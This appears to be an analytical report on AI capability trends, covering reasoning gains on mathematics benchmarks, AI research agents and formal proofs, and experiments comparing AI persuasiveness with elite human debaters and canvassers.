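Studies of single models on AIME problems differ in how much they gained from thinking for longer:

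- In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), a model's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at about 3,000 tokens. When researchers added words that prompted it to continue, it kept improving and overtook its original performance beyond 6,144 tokens.
- *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) forced a model with 7 billion parameters to continue. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to at most 46.2% on AIME 2024, and stayed at about 36% on AIME 2025.
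- *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) examined 30 AIME 2025 problems one at a time, with 128 answers to each. With a limit of up to 128,000 tokens, a model trained to work in successive chunks reliably solved several problems that it rarely solved with shorter working. Other problems did not benefit.

The last result suggests that a smooth average curve can hide abrupt changes on individual problems, and that a model benefits more from working through a problem at length if its training has prepared it to do so.

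Thinking for too long can make a model less accurate. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy fell on both easy and difficult mathematics tests when researchers imposed a high minimum number of thinking tokens. Several independent attempts gave better results than one very long one. R1-Zero's AIME score, for example, rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek-AI took the most common answer from 16 attempts. This takes 16 times as much computation for every question. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts this recurring computation with training, which is done once.

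Outside mathematics, the benefits of reasoning are less consistent. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard medical codes to German tumour diagnoses. Turning on thinking did not raise accuracy and often lowered it, and it made answers more than 100 times slower. The task mostly requires knowing the codes, which a model is unlikely to work out by reasoning.

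*S1Arena-MM* (2026) found wider benefits on questions about images and video. Thinking for up to 2,048 tokens improved accuracy for all 13 models tested on images and for 12 on video. Some models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate when thinking was on but limited to zero tokens than when it was off. Using the zero-token setting as a baseline would therefore exaggerate the gain from thinking for those models.

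### What scale alone bought GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a much larger model than GPT-4o, with more than five times the estimated training compute, and it had no reasoning training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares both models with o3-mini, which did have reasoning training. OpenAI has not disclosed o3-mini's size but sold it as a small, inexpensive model.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o3-mini, high reasoning (%) |
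|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA, science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SimpleQA, factual knowledge | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

GPT-4o solved 3 of the 30 AIME problems, GPT-4.5 solved about 11, and o3-mini solved about 26. On science questions, which require more knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3-mini scored 26 points higher than GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored far higher than both.

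These gains are not purely the effect of size, since OpenAI also changed the training data, architecture and post-training. They also don't suggest that making models larger had stopped working. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate a trend in the benefits of pre-training, and concludes that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicts.

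In the 2025 conversation study, GPT-4.5's persuasive effect was 10.51 pp, between those of the two versions of GPT-4o (8.62 and 11.76 pp). The same increase in scale that clearly improved mathematics, science and factual knowledge therefore did not consistently improve persuasion. This is one of the few direct comparisons that use both kinds of test on the same models, and it suggests that reasoning training can't fully explain the gap.

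Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 still scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a developer who spent $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with reasoning techniques could match a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, and the factor varies from test to test.

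Most of the recent gain in mathematics comes from reasoning training and inference compute, which the persuasion studies of scale did not vary. Comparing the slopes from those studies with the recent rise in mathematics scores therefore partly compares the effect of scale with the effect of reasoning training and inference compute.

### Progress over time

Individual tests are poor measures of long-term trends because, as Epoch AI notes, models tend to saturate them within one to three years. The ECI avoids this problem by linking tests through models that have taken several of them. For example, one model's scores of 95% on an old test and 20% on a new one help place both tests on the same scale of difficulty.

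Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. A later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, instead splits the leading models by type and finds gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. In February 2025, when the two trends overlap, the reasoning trend was already 8.3 points higher, or about 16 months of progress at the other models' rate.

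The estimated turning point in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning training can't have caused an acceleration that began exactly then. But the estimate depends on a few leading models and could easily be wrong by a few months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived at about the same time, and that its trends can't separate their effects.

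That report found an acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, a combined mathematics index, and the length of tasks that models can complete. It found none on WeirdML V2, where models have five attempts to submit working code and no access to tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for those conditions, though only about a year of earlier data was available. It adds that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. Persuasion could well be one of those tasks.

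The forum post *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the size of the ECI's intervals depends on modelling assumptions, so a step from 130 to 140 may not represent the same improvement as a step from 150 to 160. A different scale could make the acceleration look larger or smaller. The individual tests below don't depend on that scale.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Changes between the two |
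|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | From the original 50 problems to a corrected set of 43 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | The later score comes from OpenAI's own table |

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems written by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The outlet QbitAI (2026) reported both Tier 4 scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The later score is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI has since declared the tier saturated. In ARC-AGI-2, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, the model sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to an unstated rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. The later ARC-AGI-2 score is also for GPT-6 Astra.

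In under a year and a half, models went from solving almost none of the problems on either test to solving nearly all of them. Developers don't disclose enough about their models to show how much of these gains came from size, training and inference compute.

### Contamination, faulty questions and test software

R1-Zero's training text may have included the AIME 2024 problems, because they were online before DeepSeek-AI finished training its base model. This contamination would not easily explain the model's improvement from 15.6% to 77.9%, because its pre-training was the same at both scores. Reasoning training might have made it better at recalling the answers, but testing it on newer problems provides a check on this.

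In January 2025, just before AIME 2025, DeepSeek released the 7-billion-parameter model used in the forced-thinking experiment. The model scored 44.9% on the 2024 problems and 35.8% on the 2025 problems. The nine-point drop may be partly because the 2024 problems were in its training data and partly because the 2025 exam was harder. Even the lower score is close to what the far larger GPT-4.5 scored on the 2024 problems.

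Epoch AI's June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model gets no credit for solving a problem correctly if the official answer is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong official answers, a score of 5% would correspond to about 9% of the sound problems, and nearly all of the later improvement would remain.

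Test software can make a larger difference. A model takes an interactive test through a program called a harness, which passes it information and determines how much of its earlier work it can still access. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on a newer test made up of interactive environments: 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

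The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. That is still about double the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July 2026, so special software doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the other 37 points came from changing the software around the model, without changing its parameters.

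## Research tasks in which the answer is not known in advance

Reasoning-trained models have improved most on tests that come with an answer key. A CLadder question, for example, supplies the causal diagram and the probabilities. Someone investigating why patients recover starts without a diagram and has to decide what to measure, propose an explanation, and give it up if new data contradict it. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that an ordinary problem has a fixed question and goal, while in discovery the question changes as evidence comes in.

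Reasoning-trained models are far better than earlier models at simple versions of this task. The gains are smaller and less certain on tasks that resemble real research. They are also harder to measure, because someone has to judge the result when nobody knows the answer in advance.

### Finding an altered law of physics

Researchers can keep the scoring simple by writing a law into a simulation and testing whether a model can discover it. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered 12 well-known laws of physics, for instance by changing an exponent, so that a model can't recite the answer from memory. They made 108 altered laws and put each into three settings, which gave 324 tasks. The model chooses the inputs for each experiment, receives the results, and then submits a formula.

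Suppose the force of gravity were inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. A model could keep both masses fixed and double the distance. Under Newton's law the force would fall to 25% of its previous value, but here it falls to about 35%, because 1/2^1.5 is about 0.35. The model could then vary each mass separately. In the two harder settings, the model observes only effects of the force, such as an object's motion, and has to infer the force using other equations in the prompt.

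A formula counts as correct if it has the right mathematical form, regardless of the values of its constants. A language model compares each formula with the hidden law, and its judgments matched those of human experts 98.3% of the time.

| Model | Reasoning-trained | Easy law on its own (%) | Hard law in a complex system (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20.1 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
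| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 47.2 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 89.6 | 3.5 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 91.0 | 2.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 92.4 | 4.9 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 98.6 | 13.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 92.4 | 29.9 | 72.9 |

o4-mini scored 71 points higher than GPT-4.1 on the easiest tasks, a gain about as large as those on competition mathematics, but only 2 points higher on the hardest. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 allow a closer comparison because they share a base model. R1 scored 42 points higher than V3 on easy laws and 56 points higher on laws of medium difficulty, but only 3.5 points higher on the hardest tasks. R1 also wrote about ten times as many tokens, so the gains reflect both reasoning training and extra inference compute.

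The results also suggest that size helps more once a model has reasoning training. GPT-4.1 scored less than one point higher than GPT-4.1-mini (4.6%), while GPT-5 scored 21 points higher than GPT-5-mini. The "mini" versions are presumably smaller.

When Zheng and colleagues added random noise to the measurements, even the smallest amount they tested reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13 to 15%. As they added more, the model found the correct form of the law less and less often, but its formulas still predicted the data about equally well.

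Letting the models run code raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.3% to 16.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 48.3% to 37.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that code helped weaker models with arithmetic, while stronger models used it to refine an early guess instead of looking for a better one. They describe their evidence for this as only suggestive.

Yu and colleagues examined the failures of a small, recent model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench and on a similar test about enzyme reactions. Its most common failure on NewtonBench was making claims that its own data didn't support, while the most common on the enzyme test was considering too few hypotheses. In roughly a quarter of the failures on each test, the model identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

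The team then built software that records each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. Whenever the model proposes a new hypothesis, the software has it choose among four candidates, and before the model submits an answer, the software shows it the whole record. With the same number of experiments, this improved accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% over the best alternative method. Some of the difficulty is therefore in keeping track of an investigation, which software can help with. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), another test on which the team tried the software, also requires an explanation in words and compares it with a list of points written by people.

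### Proposing good laws and choosing the best one

Altered textbook laws are still far from current science. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes 118 problems from recent research in six disciplines and turns each into two tasks. In the first, the model receives real data and tries to find a formula that predicts new observations better than the published formulas do. In the second, it experiments on a simulation governed by a new variant of a published formula and has to recover that variant.

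| Model | Hidden law recovered (%) | Fit to real data (%) | Scientific validity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5 | 20.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.7 | 40.7 | 77.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3 | 50.1 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1 | 40.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-6 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0 | 44.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 80.8 |

In the first two columns, 50% is the score for doing as well as a published formula. On hidden laws, a model earns 50% for submitting the published formula without the new terms, so Claude Opus 4.8 did no better on average than if it had submitted that formula every time. GPT-6 got a little under halfway from there to full recovery of the law. On real data, 50% means matching the best published formula, which the leading models roughly did.

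Progress was uneven. GPT-6 was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at recovering hidden laws, but the results do not establish that it was better at fitting real data or respecting scientific constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 10 points lower than GPT-5.5 both at recovering hidden laws and at fitting real data.

The validity score is the share of a problem's scientific requirements that a formula meets, such as behaving sensibly at extreme values. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem and found that the formula with the better fit also had the higher validity score in only 53.6% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. On a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

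A language model also did the judging here. On samples of 135 items, its verdicts on validity and on hidden laws agreed with the majority view of five experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

Models often proposed better laws than they submitted. The weaker models' best proposals were as good as the leading models', but the weaker models chose worse ones as their final answers. When models picked from several complete attempts, they got only a small part of the possible gain. The persuasion reward model also worked by selection. In both cases a model can produce better work than it can identify, and a good external judge would improve the results without making the model larger.

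### Two unpublished research questions

The researchers in these simulations still know the answer, or at least the formula they have to beat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. An agent is a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resemble what a prediction model was built for.

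Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

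The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses were similar to the original authors', but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. One of the original authors called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

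The agents could also request feedback from AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't reconsider the research design. This resembles the failures Yu and colleagues found in simulated physics, where a model identified contrary evidence but carried on regardless. Both agents also used less than half of their model-usage budget, so a bigger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped.

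Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. They may therefore have been harsher than outside graders. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They have not yet tested the stronger models released since.

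### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof even when nobody knew the answer in advance. The program Lean, for example, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are much harder to check. After an internal model attempted ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

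In the summer of 2026, OpenAI presented ten new results, including solutions to two problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's model produced the mathematical arguments, while staff helped write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters. None of the results had been peer reviewed at that time.

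A list of successes also doesn't show how often a model fails. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, an OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many. The article called for testing models on open problems chosen in advance and counting every failure.

Epoch AI released such a set on 1 September, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that looked especially difficult and interesting, all of them still open in August. A model has one attempt at each, with at most $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in the test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that GPT-6 Astra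 solved two of the 68 (3%).

The same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the problems already had answers. A nearly perfect score on very difficult problems with known answers is therefore a poor guide to performance on open ones. The gap doesn't show that a problem is harder for a model just because its answer is unknown, since the Erdős test is demanding in other ways. Open problems are the ones that mathematicians have failed to solve, and Bloom picked difficult ones even among those. The test also requires a complete formal proof within a fixed budget.

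By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs earlier that month. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reports that many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Mathematicians have to check those by reading them, which will take far longer than producing them did.

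The increase from two to 17 is a sign of rapid progress, but it isn't a comparison of two models under the same conditions. The first figure comes from one attempt per problem on a fixed budget, while the second includes everyone's solutions, whatever they cost.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (23 September 2026) reports that Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system resembles CRISPR, the microbial defence system from which biologists developed gene-editing tools, but its function is still unknown.

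Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 candidates, which the company narrowed down to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme.

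Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years and had not yet published its results. The team had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings with it in the process. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

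If Mestre's account is right, another team had already seen the same thing, which makes the finding more credible but means Claude wasn't the first to find it. Outsiders can't tell whether Claude worked it out independently without knowing what was in its training data. No scientific journal has reviewed the work. So far, the only people to assess it have been Anthropic's own scientists and outside experts commenting in the press, some of whom called the finding interesting but preliminary.

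Even if Claude found the system independently, people chose the enzyme and the database, and the agents searched far more sequences than a person could have read. This kind of search is useful to biologists, but it doesn't require a model to revise a failed hypothesis, the step at which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment went wrong.

### When the judge is a reader

When no program can check the answer, a model's score depends on what a reader thinks of its write-up. The reader may judge a wrong paper correct because it is clear and confident. In the political conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Expert reviewers know far more about their subject than the participants in those conversations did, but they seldom have time to check everything.

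No study appears to directly measure how often experts accept a well-written AI paper with wrong conclusions. Researchers could test this the way they test political persuasion, by randomly assigning reviewers to read a clear or a confusing account of the same flawed study and counting how many in each group notice the flaw.

Peer review decisions depend partly on chance. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A developer who submits many AI-written papers can therefore expect some acceptances by luck, and doesn't have to report the rejections.

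In 2025, one of three manuscripts written by an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a machine-learning workshop. But in 2026, the graders in the Kirgis study rejected both papers written by agents running on a much newer model. Workshops have lower standards than NeurIPS, and the graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they were better able to see that the papers' conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

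The agents' papers in that study were not persuasive, however. One grader described the prose as "dense and heavily hedged", even after the researchers had asked the agents to make it more readable. Better writing would have raised the marks for clarity, and perhaps the overall score, without improving the research. Human ratings of open-ended research can therefore rise because a model reasons better or because it presents its work better, and readers can't tell which from the rating alone.

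## Contests with expert humans and the evidence for a limit in listeners

Experts may misjudge the quality of an AI-written research paper. Listeners could limit the results of persuasion experiments in a different way, because people who talk about politics with an AI may change their minds only so far, however good its arguments are. If the best models had already reached that limit, their persuasive effect would stay flat while their reasoning improved. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against a limit at the level human experts reach, because AI systems far exceeded that level. The experiments don't show whether there is a higher limit.

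### What a human ceiling would predict

According to the human ceiling hypothesis, no persuader can produce an average change in opinion greater than a limit, L, for a given issue, audience and setting. L depends on the listeners, not on the persuader. As a persuader improves, the effect rises towards L and levels off. The hypothesis can explain the gap between persuasion and reasoning only if current models are already close to L.

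It leads to two predictions:

- Strong persuaders of every kind should have about the same effect, just below L.
- Once a persuader is close to L, changes of method should make almost no difference.

If L were 10 pp, a good canvasser, a champion debater and a leading language model might all have effects between 9 and 10 pp, and better instructions could add at most 1 pp to the model's.

Neither pattern would prove that a ceiling exists. Strong persuaders could end up at the same level because they all use the same arguments, and a new method could fail because it is no better than the old one. But if one persuader clearly beats the others, there is no ceiling at the others' level.

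The hypothesis is about belief change, meaning how far opinions have moved by the end of a message or conversation. It is easily confused with limits on attention (how many people will listen, and for how long) and retention (how much of the change is left weeks or months later). An experiment that pays people to take part and questions them immediately afterwards measures only belief change.

### Reasons to expect a ceiling

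Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber for the idea of hard psychological limits. *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), by Sperber, Mercier and others, argues that people routinely check what they hear against their existing beliefs and their trust in the speaker. If so, greater eloquence would help a speaker little when the listener finds the claim implausible. The theory explains why persuasion is difficult, but it doesn't give a value for L.

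Research on election campaigns has often found small effects. In the paper on their 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments on political advertising by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), who found small effects regardless of message, sender, audience or context. A low limit on how far listeners can be persuaded would produce roughly this pattern. However, Hackenburg and colleagues also cite field experiments by Broockman and Kalla in which canvassers durably changed people's attitudes through longer conversations.

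Small advertising effects may therefore reflect what advertisements contain. Broockman and Kalla (2023) found that political messages persuade more when they contain more information and when they concern candidates voters know less about. A short advertisement about a famous candidate contains little information and concerns someone voters already know well, so it may have little effect even if its viewers are open to persuasion.

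Several early experiments with language models also looked like evidence for a limit. In the static-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal details about each reader and found no significant gain from tailoring its messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised messages nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

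The last result conflicts with the 2025 conversation study, in which talking with a model was much more persuasive than reading its message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their study was much larger. A smaller experiment can easily miss a difference of 3 percentage points, so finding no clear difference between methods was weak evidence that they were equally persuasive.

### The contests

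Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with skilled human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, listeners discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. As in the 2025 study, listeners rated their agreement before and after. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

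The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters from world championships. The debaters chose their issues, could research them in advance, had about five practice conversations each, and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were told to focus on facts and evidence, which had worked best in the 2025 study.

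| Persuader | Persuasive effect (pp) | Words per message | Seconds before replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | – | – |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | – | – |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 54 | 95 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 59 | 110 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 | 55 | 92 |
| AI | 13.9 | 294 | under 1 |

The 13.9 pp figure combines the first two experiments. Comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable than subtracting one row from another. In these comparisons, the AI beat the elite debaters by 6.0 pp, the coached debaters by 4.1 pp and the canvassers by 5.9 pp. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career.

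The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. After coaching, their effect was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the first experiment. Some of this increase could be due to differences between the two experiments, or to which debaters came back, since 56 took part before coaching and 43 after.

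None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average. Each elite debater had only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's effect precisely, so the spread within each group is more informative. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points between persuaders in the same group, so a debater who matched the AI would be eight standard deviations above the average debater. Among the elite debaters, they found no differences beyond what chance would produce.

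The AI moved the same kind of listeners about 4 pp further than the coached debaters did, so something other than the listeners must have limited the debaters. The results for people alone could have suggested that listeners had a limit of about 10 pp, because the debaters hardly differed from one another and intensive coaching added little. Method didn't seem to matter much either. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

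The rules of the contest were partly responsible for the AI's lead. Nobody could copy and paste text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, but also slowed them down. The listeners were also paid strangers, and a friend or a trusted doctor might do better than any of these persuaders. Under these conditions, the AI was ahead in 45 of 49 subgroups of listeners.

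### Slowing the AI down

To find out whether the AI's speed and length gave it the advantage, the team added a version that had to write as briefly and as slowly as an elite debater. Delaying a reply is easy, but models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the team reset each model's target length every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the overall target, p is the share of planned conversations already completed, and M is the model's average length so far. The team set E at 51 words to match the elite debaters. Suppose a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its overall average back to 51.

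The constrained AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unconstrained one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the drop to lower information density, the explanation they proposed in 2025. The constrained AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about equally strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders.

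Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Limiting the AI to human length and speed lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. They also found the constrained AI more human-like.

The 89% figure makes the explanation look more certain than it is. It comes from only 13 group averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual listeners. The team also changed message length, speed and the number of claims at the same time. Long, fast messages may have worked partly by giving listeners less time to think of objections. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which counts against an explanation based on length alone.

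Counting only accurate claims gave a weaker fit, with an R² of 0.75. Outside researchers can use the team's claim counts but can't check most of them against the conversations. The team published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

### Diminishing returns from more claims

Going from 12 claims to 37 is log₂(37/12) = 1.62 doublings, so the loss of 4.2 percentage points (pp) works out to about 2.6 pp per doubling. The table extends this curve in both directions from the AI's 37 claims.

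| Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect on the curve (pp) | Gain per added claim (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 | – |
| 24 | 12.3 | 0.22 |
| 48 | 14.9 | 0.11 |
| 96 | 17.5 | 0.05 |

As with model size, the curve has no maximum, but following it soon becomes impractical. Six messages of 294 words come to about 1,800 words, which an adult reading 240 words a minute would finish in seven or eight minutes, about half of a typical conversation. At the same number of words per claim, 96 claims would take about 19 minutes to read, longer than the whole conversation. A persuader who relies on volume may therefore use up the listener's time before reaching any limit on how far beliefs can change.

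The political scientist John Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model would also predict diminishing returns. In this model, people answer a survey question by drawing on whatever considerations come to mind, so a new argument affects their answer less if they already have many.

In a simplified example, someone has 50 considerations, half on each side, and rates their agreement at 50 out of 100. If 12 claims add 12 considerations in favour, then 37 of 62 are in favour, or about 60%. That gain of 9.7 points matches the constrained AI's effect. By the same calculation, 37 claims should produce a gain of 21 points, but the unconstrained AI gained only 14, so returns diminished faster than simple averaging predicts. Listeners may have skipped some of the claims, or the later ones may have been weaker.

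### Whether the AI's arguments were better

The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters suggests that, word for word, the AI's arguments were about as persuasive as theirs. The models in the contests were far better at mathematics and science than earlier generations. If that improvement had also made their arguments much better, the difference should have been visible even in short messages. The tie therefore gives some support to capability divergence, the hypothesis that persuasion and reasoning are different abilities.

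*This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a similar result from formal debates between a language model and human experts. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

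The tie supports only limited conclusions. The AI tied with some of the world's best debaters, who had been specially coached, so the result is no sign that it argued badly. The measured difference is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about ±1.6 pp if changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. The AI may also have been at a disadvantage, because the instruction to concentrate on facts had worked in conversations where models could write as much as they liked. A model trained to make one strong point in 50 words might have done better.

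The tie would also fit a ceiling that applies only to short, slow conversations, which would explain why two very different persuaders reached the same level under the same restrictions. Researchers could test this by keeping the restrictions and giving the AI better instructions or a reward model trained on short exchanges. If its effect stayed at about 10 percentage points whatever they tried, such a ceiling would become more plausible.

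### Donations

Someone who reports a new opinion may not act on it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at prompting political action. They therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment.

Listeners talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Listeners could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, an approach that had worked well in earlier research on political action.

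Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence (95% interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

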